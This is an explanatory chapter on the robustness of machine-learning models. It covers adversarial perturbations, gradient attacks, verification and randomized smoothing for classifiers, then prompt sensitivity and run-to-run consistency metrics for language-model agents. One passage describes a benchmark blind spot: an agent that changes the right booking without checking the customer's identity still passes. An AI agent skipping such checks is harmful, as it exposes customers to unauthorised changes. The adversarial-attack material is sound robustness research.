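A recession affects all of System C's applicants, whatever C has learned, but an applicant who slants her answers uses what C rewards to look for a small change to her form that will turn a refusal into an approval. A change to an input chosen to make the system fail is called an adversarial perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write that an adversary can usually make a network misclassify an image by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. The change can also be visible but look harmless, like the small sticker described by Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, that causes models to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

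### Neighbourhoods and distances

A worst-case test has to limit how much an attacker can change the input. An attacker who could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would change the model's answer, but the new answer would be correct. Researchers therefore define a neighbourhood around each input x, usually all inputs within some distance ε of x, and assume that every input in it has the same correct answer as x. This neighbourhood is the condition set for x.

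How far apart two inputs are depends on the measure. The straight-line distance (L2) is the one a ruler gives. The largest-coordinate distance (L∞) is the biggest change to any single number. The sum distance (L1) adds up the changes to all the numbers. Take a classifier with two inputs that answers "yes" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above zero. At the point (1, 1) its score is 7, so an attacker has to lower the score by 7 to reach the boundary:

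| Distance | Calculation | Distance to the boundary | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 7 / √(3² + 4²) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Largest-coordinate | 7 / (3 + 4) | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | 7 / 4 | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |

Under the largest-coordinate limit, the attacker can lower both numbers by the full amount. Under the sum limit, the best attack applies the full amount to x₂ alone, because x₂ has the larger weight.

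The choice of distance can also determine which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second classifier answers "yes" whenever x₁ is above −0.2. Its boundary is 1.2 away from (1, 1) by all three measures. The first classifier is more robust in straight-line distance (1.4 versus 1.2) but less robust in largest-coordinate distance (1.0 versus 1.2).

The distance measures differ much more for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a largest-coordinate distance of 0.03 but a straight-line distance of about 1.7. None of these distances matches human perception well. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left may change thousands of numbers, but the photograph looks the same. Hornischer notes that researchers generally regard the right choice of distance as an open problem.

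### Robust accuracy, minimal perturbation and certified radius

The minimal perturbation of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. For the linear classifier at (1, 1), it is 1.4. A certified radius is a distance within which the answer provably stays the same. It can't exceed the minimal perturbation, and it may be far smaller if the proof is crude.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. It equals one minus the adversarial error rate, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define as

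R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of loss(f(x + r), y) ]

Here f is the model, S is the set of permitted changes, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over inputs. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because the maximum is taken inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for every input.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε. Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with minimal perturbations of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. Its robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at ε = 0.4 and 20% at ε = 1. If a second model also classifies four correctly, each with a minimal perturbation of 0.6, its robust accuracy is higher than the first model's at ε = 0.4 (80%) but lower at ε = 1 (0%).

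A certified radius measures how stable a prediction is, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a model classifies a tumour as healthy tissue with a large certified radius, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every scan within that radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the answer is correct and the certified radius is large enough.

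Minimal perturbations and certified radii are local because each concerns the surroundings of one input. A global claim covers every input the system may receive. Robust accuracy averages many local results to estimate how often the model will withstand an attack on new inputs from the same distribution. It doesn't guarantee the result for any particular input, so a bank whose model has 74% robust accuracy can't tell from that figure which applicants could flip their decisions.

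### Attacks

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas most attacks keep the parameters fixed and adjust the input to raise it. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, starts at or near x, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each number in the input would raise the loss, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step leaves the neighbourhood, the method moves the input back to the closest permitted point. It then repeats the process from the new input.

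A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust at that input, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates this with 50 images, of which a model classifies 46 (92%) correctly. With the same model and images, accuracy falls to 58% under a simple attack, 54% under a stronger one, and 52% when another attack is added.

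A defence can also hide the direction an attack would follow. For example, if a classifier rounds its inputs before using them, a very small step doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls, even though misclassified inputs may be as close as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Cohen and his colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences supported only by experiments. For this reason, Croce and colleagues generally admit only models that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They also invite outsiders to design attacks for particular models, because developers can learn to beat a standard set of attacks.

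### Formal verification

A verifier tries to prove that no permitted change alters the answer. The basic technique passes a whole range of inputs through the network instead of a single one. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The network outputs "yes" when y is above zero. A tester wants to prove that it outputs "yes" for every x between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1 over that range, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the claim because it assumes that both units can equal 1 for the same x, which they can't.

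The verifier can split the range at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0, so y is at least 0.5. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0, and y is again at least 0.5. Together, the two bounds prove the claim. This procedure is called branch and bound. In a network with many units, it can require so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. Given enough time, an exact method either proves that no harmful change exists or reports that one does. A conservative method either proves that none exists or reaches no conclusion, which can happen even when the model is robust. Exact methods often use SMT or mixed-integer optimisation solvers. These solvers are symbolic systems, and a soundness bug in one can produce a false certificate for the learned model. Rounding can also cause errors, because a proof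 in exact arithmetic may not hold for a network that runs with rounded numbers.

According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 no exact verification method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of single units). Even networks of that size could be verified only if they had been trained in a way that limited what they could learn. The second part of the ISO/IEC series on neural networks is about formal methods.

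### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the size limit with randomised smoothing, which takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, to certify instead. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

If there are two classes, and f gives the more common answer with probability p, then g's answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

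R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The proof bounds how badly f could behave given only that p is 0.9. Moving x shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. After a move of length d, the share of the cloud still on the original side is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers that share from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the majority can flip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

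With more than two classes, the general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up class. If f returns the runner-up 5% of the time and the remaining 5% is spread over other classes, the radius rises to 0.73. For a linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier example, the boundary is 1.4 from the point (1, 1), or 2.8 standard deviations, so p is 99.7% and R is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4.

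For a neural network, a tester can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong and its radius is limited. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, the tester can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit only to about 1.9.

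On ImageNet, where no other certified defence had worked at full resolution, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Straight-line radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise can give larger radii, but it also hides detail that f needs. The guarantee applies to g, not to f, and g needs many runs of f for each answer. The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255, but a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a full-size image moves each number by only about a third of one step. The 49% is therefore a much weaker result against an attacker who may change every pixel a little.

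### The probability of failure

Smoothing uses random noise to prove a worst-case claim. A tester may instead want to know how often random changes cause errors. The tester specifies a distribution of changes, samples many changes from it, and estimates the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) classes this as statistical verification of probabilistic robustness, distinct from the formal verification that gives lower bounds on adversarial robustness.

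Suppose that one in a million small random changes to a certain image makes a model fail, and that the tester accepts a failure probability of up to one in 10,000. The model meets that standard but isn't robust in the worst case, because a harmful change exists. The tester might never see a failure, since 10,000 random draws have only a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about three million draws.

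An attacker may easily find a harmful change that random noise would almost never produce. Suppose a linear classifier receives CIFAR-10 images with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each of the 3,072 numbers. The noise typically has a Euclidean length of about 5.5. If an image is 0.475 from the decision boundary, only one noisy copy in a million crosses it, because almost all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the classifier's output. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change of length 0.475, less than a tenth of the typical noise length.

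Very rare failures are harder to estimate by plain sampling. Cohen and colleagues mention a technique by Webb and colleagues that needs fewer samples, but didn't use it because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. An estimated failure rate also holds only for the stated distribution. If the tester drew independent noise for each pixel, but rain on a lens produces streaks, an estimate of one in a million is weak evidence of how often the model will fail when driving in the rain.

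Engineers can use failure probability to measure failures of different kinds of systems in the same unit, and multiply it by how often a system runs to estimate how many failures to expect. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day, so one failure per million frames means an average of two or three failures a day. That rate may be harmless if the next frame corrects the error, but too high if a single frame can trigger the brakes.

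### Decision trees

Metrics built on gradients or curvature estimate how quickly a model's output could change near an input. They fail for decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient and curvature are zero everywhere except at the jumps, where they don't exist. A metric that treats small gradients as a sign of robustness would give every tree a perfect score.

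Suppose a decision tree answers "yes" if x₁ is above 0.2 and x₂ is above 0.7. Its gradient is zero at both (1, 1) and (1, 0.71), but the nearest input that gets a different answer is 0.3 away from the first point and 0.01 away from the second.

A single tree is easy to verify exactly because the inputs that reach each leaf form a box. In the example, one "no" box contains all points with x₁ at or below 0.2, and the other contains those with x₁ above 0.2 and x₂ at or below 0.7. The distances from (1, 1) to these boxes are 0.8 and 0.3, so the minimal perturbation is the smaller of these, 0.3. A program can check all the leaves of a large tree this way. System R's three checks also form a small tree, so the method works for hand-written thresholds as well as learned ones.

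Random forests and boosted trees add up or average the outputs of many trees, which makes them harder to verify. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most contradict one another. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 that deciding whether a harmful change of a given size exists is NP-complete for such models. A verifier can get an exact answer with mixed integer optimisation, or it can compute a cautious bound by finding the lowest output each tree could give within the neighbourhood and adding these up. If the total still gives a "yes", the answer is certified. As with the small neural network, the bound may be too pessimistic because no single input produces all those low outputs.

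### Several kinds of change at once

Most early defences assumed one type of perturbation. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a model could resist several types. They first studied an artificial task in which the answer is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the answer, while thousands of weak features are each only slightly correlated with it and consist mostly of noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the answer and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can reverse the sum but can't flip the strong feature. An attacker whose changes may total at most 2 can flip the strong feature but barely affects the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists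 the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for this task no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, the same error as always answering "+1". They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for small changes to every feature combined with rotations and shifts of an image.

The researchers acknowledge that this task is much simpler than classifying real images, so they also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained models on several attacks, using either all the altered versions of each image or only the most harmful one. Models trained to resist several types of attack were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained for one type. On MNIST, training against attacks based on three distance measures at once gave a robust accuracy of only about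 50%. Part of the reason was gradient masking, which made the models look robust to two of the attacks until the researchers used attacks that need no gradients.

They also distinguished a model's average accuracy across attack types from its accuracy against an attacker who picks the best type for each image. If a model withstands each of two attacks on 60% of images, its average is 60%. But if the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, an attacker who can use either succeeds on 80% of images, leaving a robust accuracy of 20%. An attacker can also combine half of one change with half of another, and mixing pixel changes with rotations proved stronger than either alone.

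These results are old, and the measured accuracies may have been too high even at the time. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models (2019)* notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, and such restarts could have lowered the accuracies. The proof for the artificial task still stands because it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

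### Leaderboards and competitions in 2025 and 2026

Croce and colleagues test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by allowing an attacker to change every number by up to 8 of 255 steps. The best models from selected years, according to the list in their software package as of May 2026, were:

| Year and model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.00% |
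| 2019, best model | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021, best model | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023, best model | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024, best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The package omits some models on the full leaderboard, so higher scores may exist. The best model in the table scores almost as well on ordinary images as a model with ordinary training, but its score still drops by 20 points under attack. Every model in the table would fail the bank's tolerance of 5 points.

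The top-ranked model is the best one only if attacks are common enough. The sixth-ranked model is 95.19% accurate on unaltered images and 69.71% accurate under attack. If every input is either unaltered or from an attacker, the top-ranked model makes fewer mistakes overall than the sixth only when more than about 27% of inputs come from an attacker.

Resistance to attack also does not carry over to every natural shift. In another of Croce and colleagues' demonstrations, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest artificial fog, while three models trained to resist attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The researchers add that such training helps on average across all the corruptions in the same collection.

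An annual competition is the closest thing to a leaderboard for formal verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. A typical problem consists of a network, an image, a permitted change and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds on each layer with branch and bound, came first, followed by NeuralSAT, whose design is based on that of SMT solvers.

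A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for running out of time, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally didn't know the correct answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply an input that caused it, which the organisers then ran through the network. A false proof could go unnoticed if no competitor found such an input.

On each set of problems, the best tool in the competition scored 100 and the others scored a proportion of that, so the winner's score doesn't show how many problems it solved. A tool could get full marks for solving 5 problems out of 100 if no other tool solved more. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. One competitor, NNV, included a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

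### Hornischer's impossibility result

Requiring robustness on every input creates a difficulty that better tools can't remove. The philosopher Hornischer considers a model that reads handwritten digits. The model reads an image robustly as a 2 if it also reads every relevantly similar image as a 2. Its reading of 2s is globally robust if this holds for every allowed image it reads as a 2.

Suppose that "relevantly similar" means closer than ε, and that one can turn a 2 gradually into a 7 through a series of realistic images, each closer than ε to the next. If a globally robust model classifies the first image as a 2, it must also classify the next one as a 2, and so on up to the clear 7. A model that classifies some images as a 2 and others differently therefore can't be globally robust in this sense.

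The argument also applies to written rules. System R approves a suitable applicant who earns 30,000 and refuses the same person at 29,950. If differences below 100 count as small, R's approvals aren't globally robust, even though R applies its income limit exactly as the bank intended.

Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption about gradual change and needs no particular distance. It starts from four principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour, each of which sounds reasonable:

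- Factivity: if the model shows a behaviour robustly on an image, it shows that behaviour on the image itself. This follows if every image counts as similar to itself.
- Robustness: every trustworthy behaviour is robust. Nobody should trust a reading of "7" that a few stray pixels can overturn.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some image, there is an image on which it is robustly absent. The model may waver between 1 and 7 on one image, but there should be another, such as a clear 2, that it reads as something other than 7 even after small changes.
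- Moore-closure: if reading images as a 7 is trustworthy, so is the combined behaviour "the model reads the image as a 7, or no small change can trick it into doing so".

The last name refers to the philosopher G. E. Moore and sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it", which can be true although nobody can know them.

Now suppose that reading 7s is trustworthy, and that there is a borderline image which the model doesn't read as a 7, although it reads a similar one that way. The contradiction takes four steps:

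1. The combined behaviour is absent on the borderline image, because a small change can trick the model there.
2. By Moore-closure the combined behaviour is trustworthy, so by Countermodels there is an image s on which it is robustly absent.
3. On s and on all similar images, the model therefore doesn't read a 7. No small change to s can trick it.
4. By Factivity, the combined behaviour is also absent on s itself, which means that a small change to s can trick the model. This contradicts step 3.

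So no such borderline image can exist. The Robustness principle rules out a boundary from the other side, since if the model classifies an image as a 7, it also classifies all similar images as 7s. A trustworthy behaviour must therefore be the same across all similar images, which Hornischer calls triviality. His proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument that if all truths can be known, all truths are already known.

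Useful classifiers require either accepting triviality or giving up a principle, and Hornischer's choice depends on what robustness means. Uniform robustness, which uses the same ε for every input, satisfies all four principles, so it is trivial wherever a chain of small steps links the inputs. It can still work if the realistic images fall into separate clusters with gaps wider than ε, because the model can give one answer in each cluster. Many tasks have no such gaps, and Hornischer considers uniform robustness too strong for them.

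Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some ε above zero, which can shrink near the decision boundary. It avoids triviality by giving up Countermodels. A small change to a borderline image can make the model misclassify it, but the image's vulnerability is never robust, because arbitrarily close to it there are other images that each have a safe distance, however small.

This version is too weak. Suppose a network calculates a score that varies continuously with the image and reports a stop sign when the score exceeds 0.9. If an image scores 0.9001, its score will stay above 0.9 under any small enough change, so the report counts as robust even if the network was badly trained and the change has to be smaller than the computer's rounding error.

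Hornischer also considers a probabilistic version, in which a behaviour is robust if it appears on a large enough share of nearby inputs, with closer inputs usually given more weight. This version can avoid triviality without making every network count as robust, and he regards it as promising but unfinished. He mentions other possible solutions, including a non-classical logic, a notion of similarity closer to human perception, and numerical measures of robustness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

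Testers who report robust accuracy or minimal perturbations already use numerical measures. A model with a robust accuracy of 74% can still have a decision boundary, because images close to the boundary count as failures. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who requires a model to keep every answer under all changes up to a fixed size. If realistic inputs lead gradually from one class to another, no useful classifier can meet that requirement, even with further training.

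## Robustness of language models and agents

A classifier returns a label, so a tester only has to check whether a perturbation makes the label wrong. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the likely next tokens. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, and feeds each result back to the model. It is harder to tell whether a system has maintained its performance when its output is free text or a sequence of actions.

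### Scoring, chance and early mistakes

A language model can give the same correct answer in different words, such as "The flight leaves at 9:40" and "departure is at twenty to ten", but a program that compares answers with a stored sentence will reject one of them. The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a finding. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs of four models to see whether agents that act the same way every time are also right more often. On the hardest questions, three of the models seemed to do worse when they acted consistently, but only under a rule that accepted approximate matches. Under a rule based on shared words, consistent behaviour was associated with accuracy 9 to 16 points higher in all four models.

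Testers can avoid the problem by scoring what an agent does instead of what it writes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service conversations and compares the database at the end of each one with the state it should be in. The phrasing of the agent's replies doesn't affect the score. But the final database doesn't show what steps the agent took, so an agent that changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity still passes.

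Language models can also give different results when the same task is repeated. Most choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used that setting wherever the provider allowed it and still got different results from identical runs. They point to the hardware as a cause. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

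An agent's early mistakes can carry through to its later steps. If a travel agent program takes "Friday" to be the wrong date, it searches the wrong flights, compares the wrong prices and books the wrong seat, even though each step follows correctly from the one before. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent can't undo a mistake, the agent will complete only about 37% of such tasks. Real agents notice and recover from some of their errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows why results on single steps are a poor guide to performance on a long task.

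### Rewording and reformatting a question

A tester can check a language model's robustness by changing the words or layout of a text while keeping its meaning. With images, the tester has to choose a maximum distance from the original and assume that every picture within it has the same correct answer.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied the effect of changing only the layout of a prompt (the text that a user gives to a model). A prompt may label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", put those labels in capitals, or replace the colon with a dash or a line break. It may also number the options (A), [A] or I. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates such variants and sampled ten plausible formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they calculated the spread,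 which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.

The median spread in scores across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models, adding more worked examples to the prompt and training models to follow instructions did not remove the effect. In a separate test of GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format.

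Some of the spread between the best and worst of ten scores arises by chance. If a model were 70% accurate in every format, and a tester used a fresh set of 1,000 questions for each, the spread would typically be about 4.5 points. Using the same questions for every format makes this spread smaller. Chance may therefore account for part of the median spread, but it can't account for a spread of 76 points. However, Sclar and colleagues note that testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread over all formats.

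A robustness claim needs a baseline, and no prompt format is an obvious choice. A developer would report the full gap between the best and worst scores as a loss if the baseline happened to be the best format, but no loss if it happened to be the worst. The lowest score across the stated formats doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, so a floor on the score is easier to apply to prompts than a tolerance for loss.

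All the models in that study are now old. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. For each task, they had another model write five rewordings of the instructions. Their measure, prompt robustness, is

R = min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original ones, 1)

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, this figure ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 when averaged over two benchmarks. The most sensitive agent therefore lost about 24% of its successes when the instructions changed, and the least sensitive lost about 4%.

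How much performance dropped when requests were reworded depended on the kind of task. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, which uses customer-service tasks, but several dropped markedly on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that require web browsing and work with files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to few valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can send the agent to different websites, and the misunderstanding grows from there.

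Formatting seems to matter less than it did, at least in the data that tools return. Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers reordered fields, changed date formats or renamed parameters. The earlier test changed the layout of an exam-style question instead, so this one doesn't replicate it.

An agent can have a prompt robustness (R) of 1 even if wording affects its results. If rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, accuracy stays the same and R is 1, although twenty results depended on how users phrased their requests. The cap at 1 causes the opposite error, understating robustness. Chance raises a perfectly robust agent's accuracy about as often as it lowers it, but only the decreases affect R, so the agent scores slightly below 1 on average.

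### Renumbering a question

A tester can also change a question so that its answer changes in a known way. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. It turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, plus conditions that kept the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions that required the same reasoning as the original 100.

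The researchers ran 25 models on these sets. The gap between a model's best and worst set was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

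Chance alone could produce the gaps of 12 and 15 points, so they don't show that some sets were harder than others. Over 50 sets of 100 questions, a model with an 80% chance of solving each question would typically score about 18 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The gaps do show that the models had not mastered every template, because a model that could solve a problem with any numbers would solve it in all 50 sets.

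Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models may have scored higher on the original questions because some of them had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Leakage alone could explain the drop in scores on the new questions, so the effect of adding irrelevant clauses is better evidence for this hypothesis. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored almost as well on the new questions as on the original ones. The study is therefore more useful today for its method than as a description of current models. Anyone can use a template to generate new questions whose answers a model can't have memorised.

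### Identical runs and pass^k

If results vary between identical runs of a task, testers usually call this a lack of consistency. It is not a loss of robustness, because the conditions have not changed. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

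Suppose that Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on four tasks out of five and never on the fifth:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 (all four runs succeed) | 41% | 80% |
| pass@4 (at least one of four succeeds) | 99.8% | 80% |

A's pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. B's is 80% however often it repeats the tasks. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unattended would probably prefer B, because its managers can find the kind of task on which B fails and give that to a person. A programmer who can check each result automatically would prefer A and run it again after a failure.

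Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, and raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high a figure on average. If a task's true success rate is 80% and a tester runs it five times, this simple method gives an average of 52% for pass^4, well above the true 41%. Yao and colleagues' estimator avoids this bias by calculating the share of possible sets of four runs that contain only successes. Five successes out of five give 100%, four give 20% (one set out of five), and three or fewer give zero, which averages out to 41%. More runs also reduce the simple method's bias. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, uses 20 runs per task, which would lower the simple method's average in this example to about 44%.

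Some papers call consistency "robustness". *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, defines a "robustness measure" as pass^3 divided by average success. Agent A would score 64% and Agent B 100%. But the three runs use identical conditions, so this ratio does not measure how well an agent copes when the customer writes in another language, which is the change the benchmark is otherwise about.

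The newest models still vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what a circuit does by experimenting on its pins and then rebuild it. Each agent attempts 18 tasks twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on 28% of the tasks without guidance about the circuit's function and on 39% with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33% either way. Without guidance, each model's two scores on the same task differed by 15 to 16 points on average. With 18 tasks, one more success adds almost 6 points, so these figures don't show which model is more consistent.

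Researchers disagree about how an agent's runs of the same task differ. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar types of action each time but vary their order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), based on 1,140 runs of six models, found that agents use the same tools in the same order and vary only the details they enter. Those runs covered just 19 tasks, in which the order of steps may be more fixed than in open-ended research. The study also found that differences arise mostly in the early steps, and that only differences in the choice and order of tools were linked to failure.

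Variation between identical runs can also look like a loss of robustness. Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of success on each task, and a tester runs it once with the original instructions and once with reworded ones. Even if the rewording has no effect, A will succeed and then fail on about 16% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.2), and fail and then succeed on about another 16%. A tester who counts only the new failures will wrongly conclude that the rewording caused them. To separate chance from a real loss, the tester has to run each task several times with both sets of instructions.

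### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability, much as ISO/IEC 25059 places it under reliability. They drew the parts from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Part | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost over five identical runs |
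| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, measured in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A would score 0.36 at its true success rate of 80%, and Agent B would score 1. The score again tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, rather than 0.

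The preprint's version of this formula wrongly gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The preprint's scores are therefore not comparable with the current ones, which range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The researchers' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Two models from OpenAI illustrate the difference, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

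| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency hardly changed. Robustness to tool faults could not improve, because GPT-5.2 already had the maximum score. Most other models are also close to the maximum on faults and formats, so overall reliability has improved slowly partly because these tests have become too easy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents face, and recommend benchmarks that can generate harder ones, such as a new version of a tool. The τ-bench figures come from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

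The results support measuring consistency and robustness separately. One agent in Princeton's table, with an accuracy of 50.3%, has the lowest outcome consistency of the fifteen (0.55) but the highest robustness to rewording (0.96). Its success varies a lot from run to run, but rewording the tasks hardly affects its average. Another agent, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has a fairly high outcome consistency of 0.80, partly because it fails so many tasks every time. As with the loan program that refuses every applicant, a measure of sameness should be paired with a minimum level of performance.

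Consistency also depends on the task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, while robustness is 0.97 and 0.95 respectively. A buyer who saw only the τ-bench scores would expect much steadier behaviour than the model shows on GAIA's open-ended research tasks.

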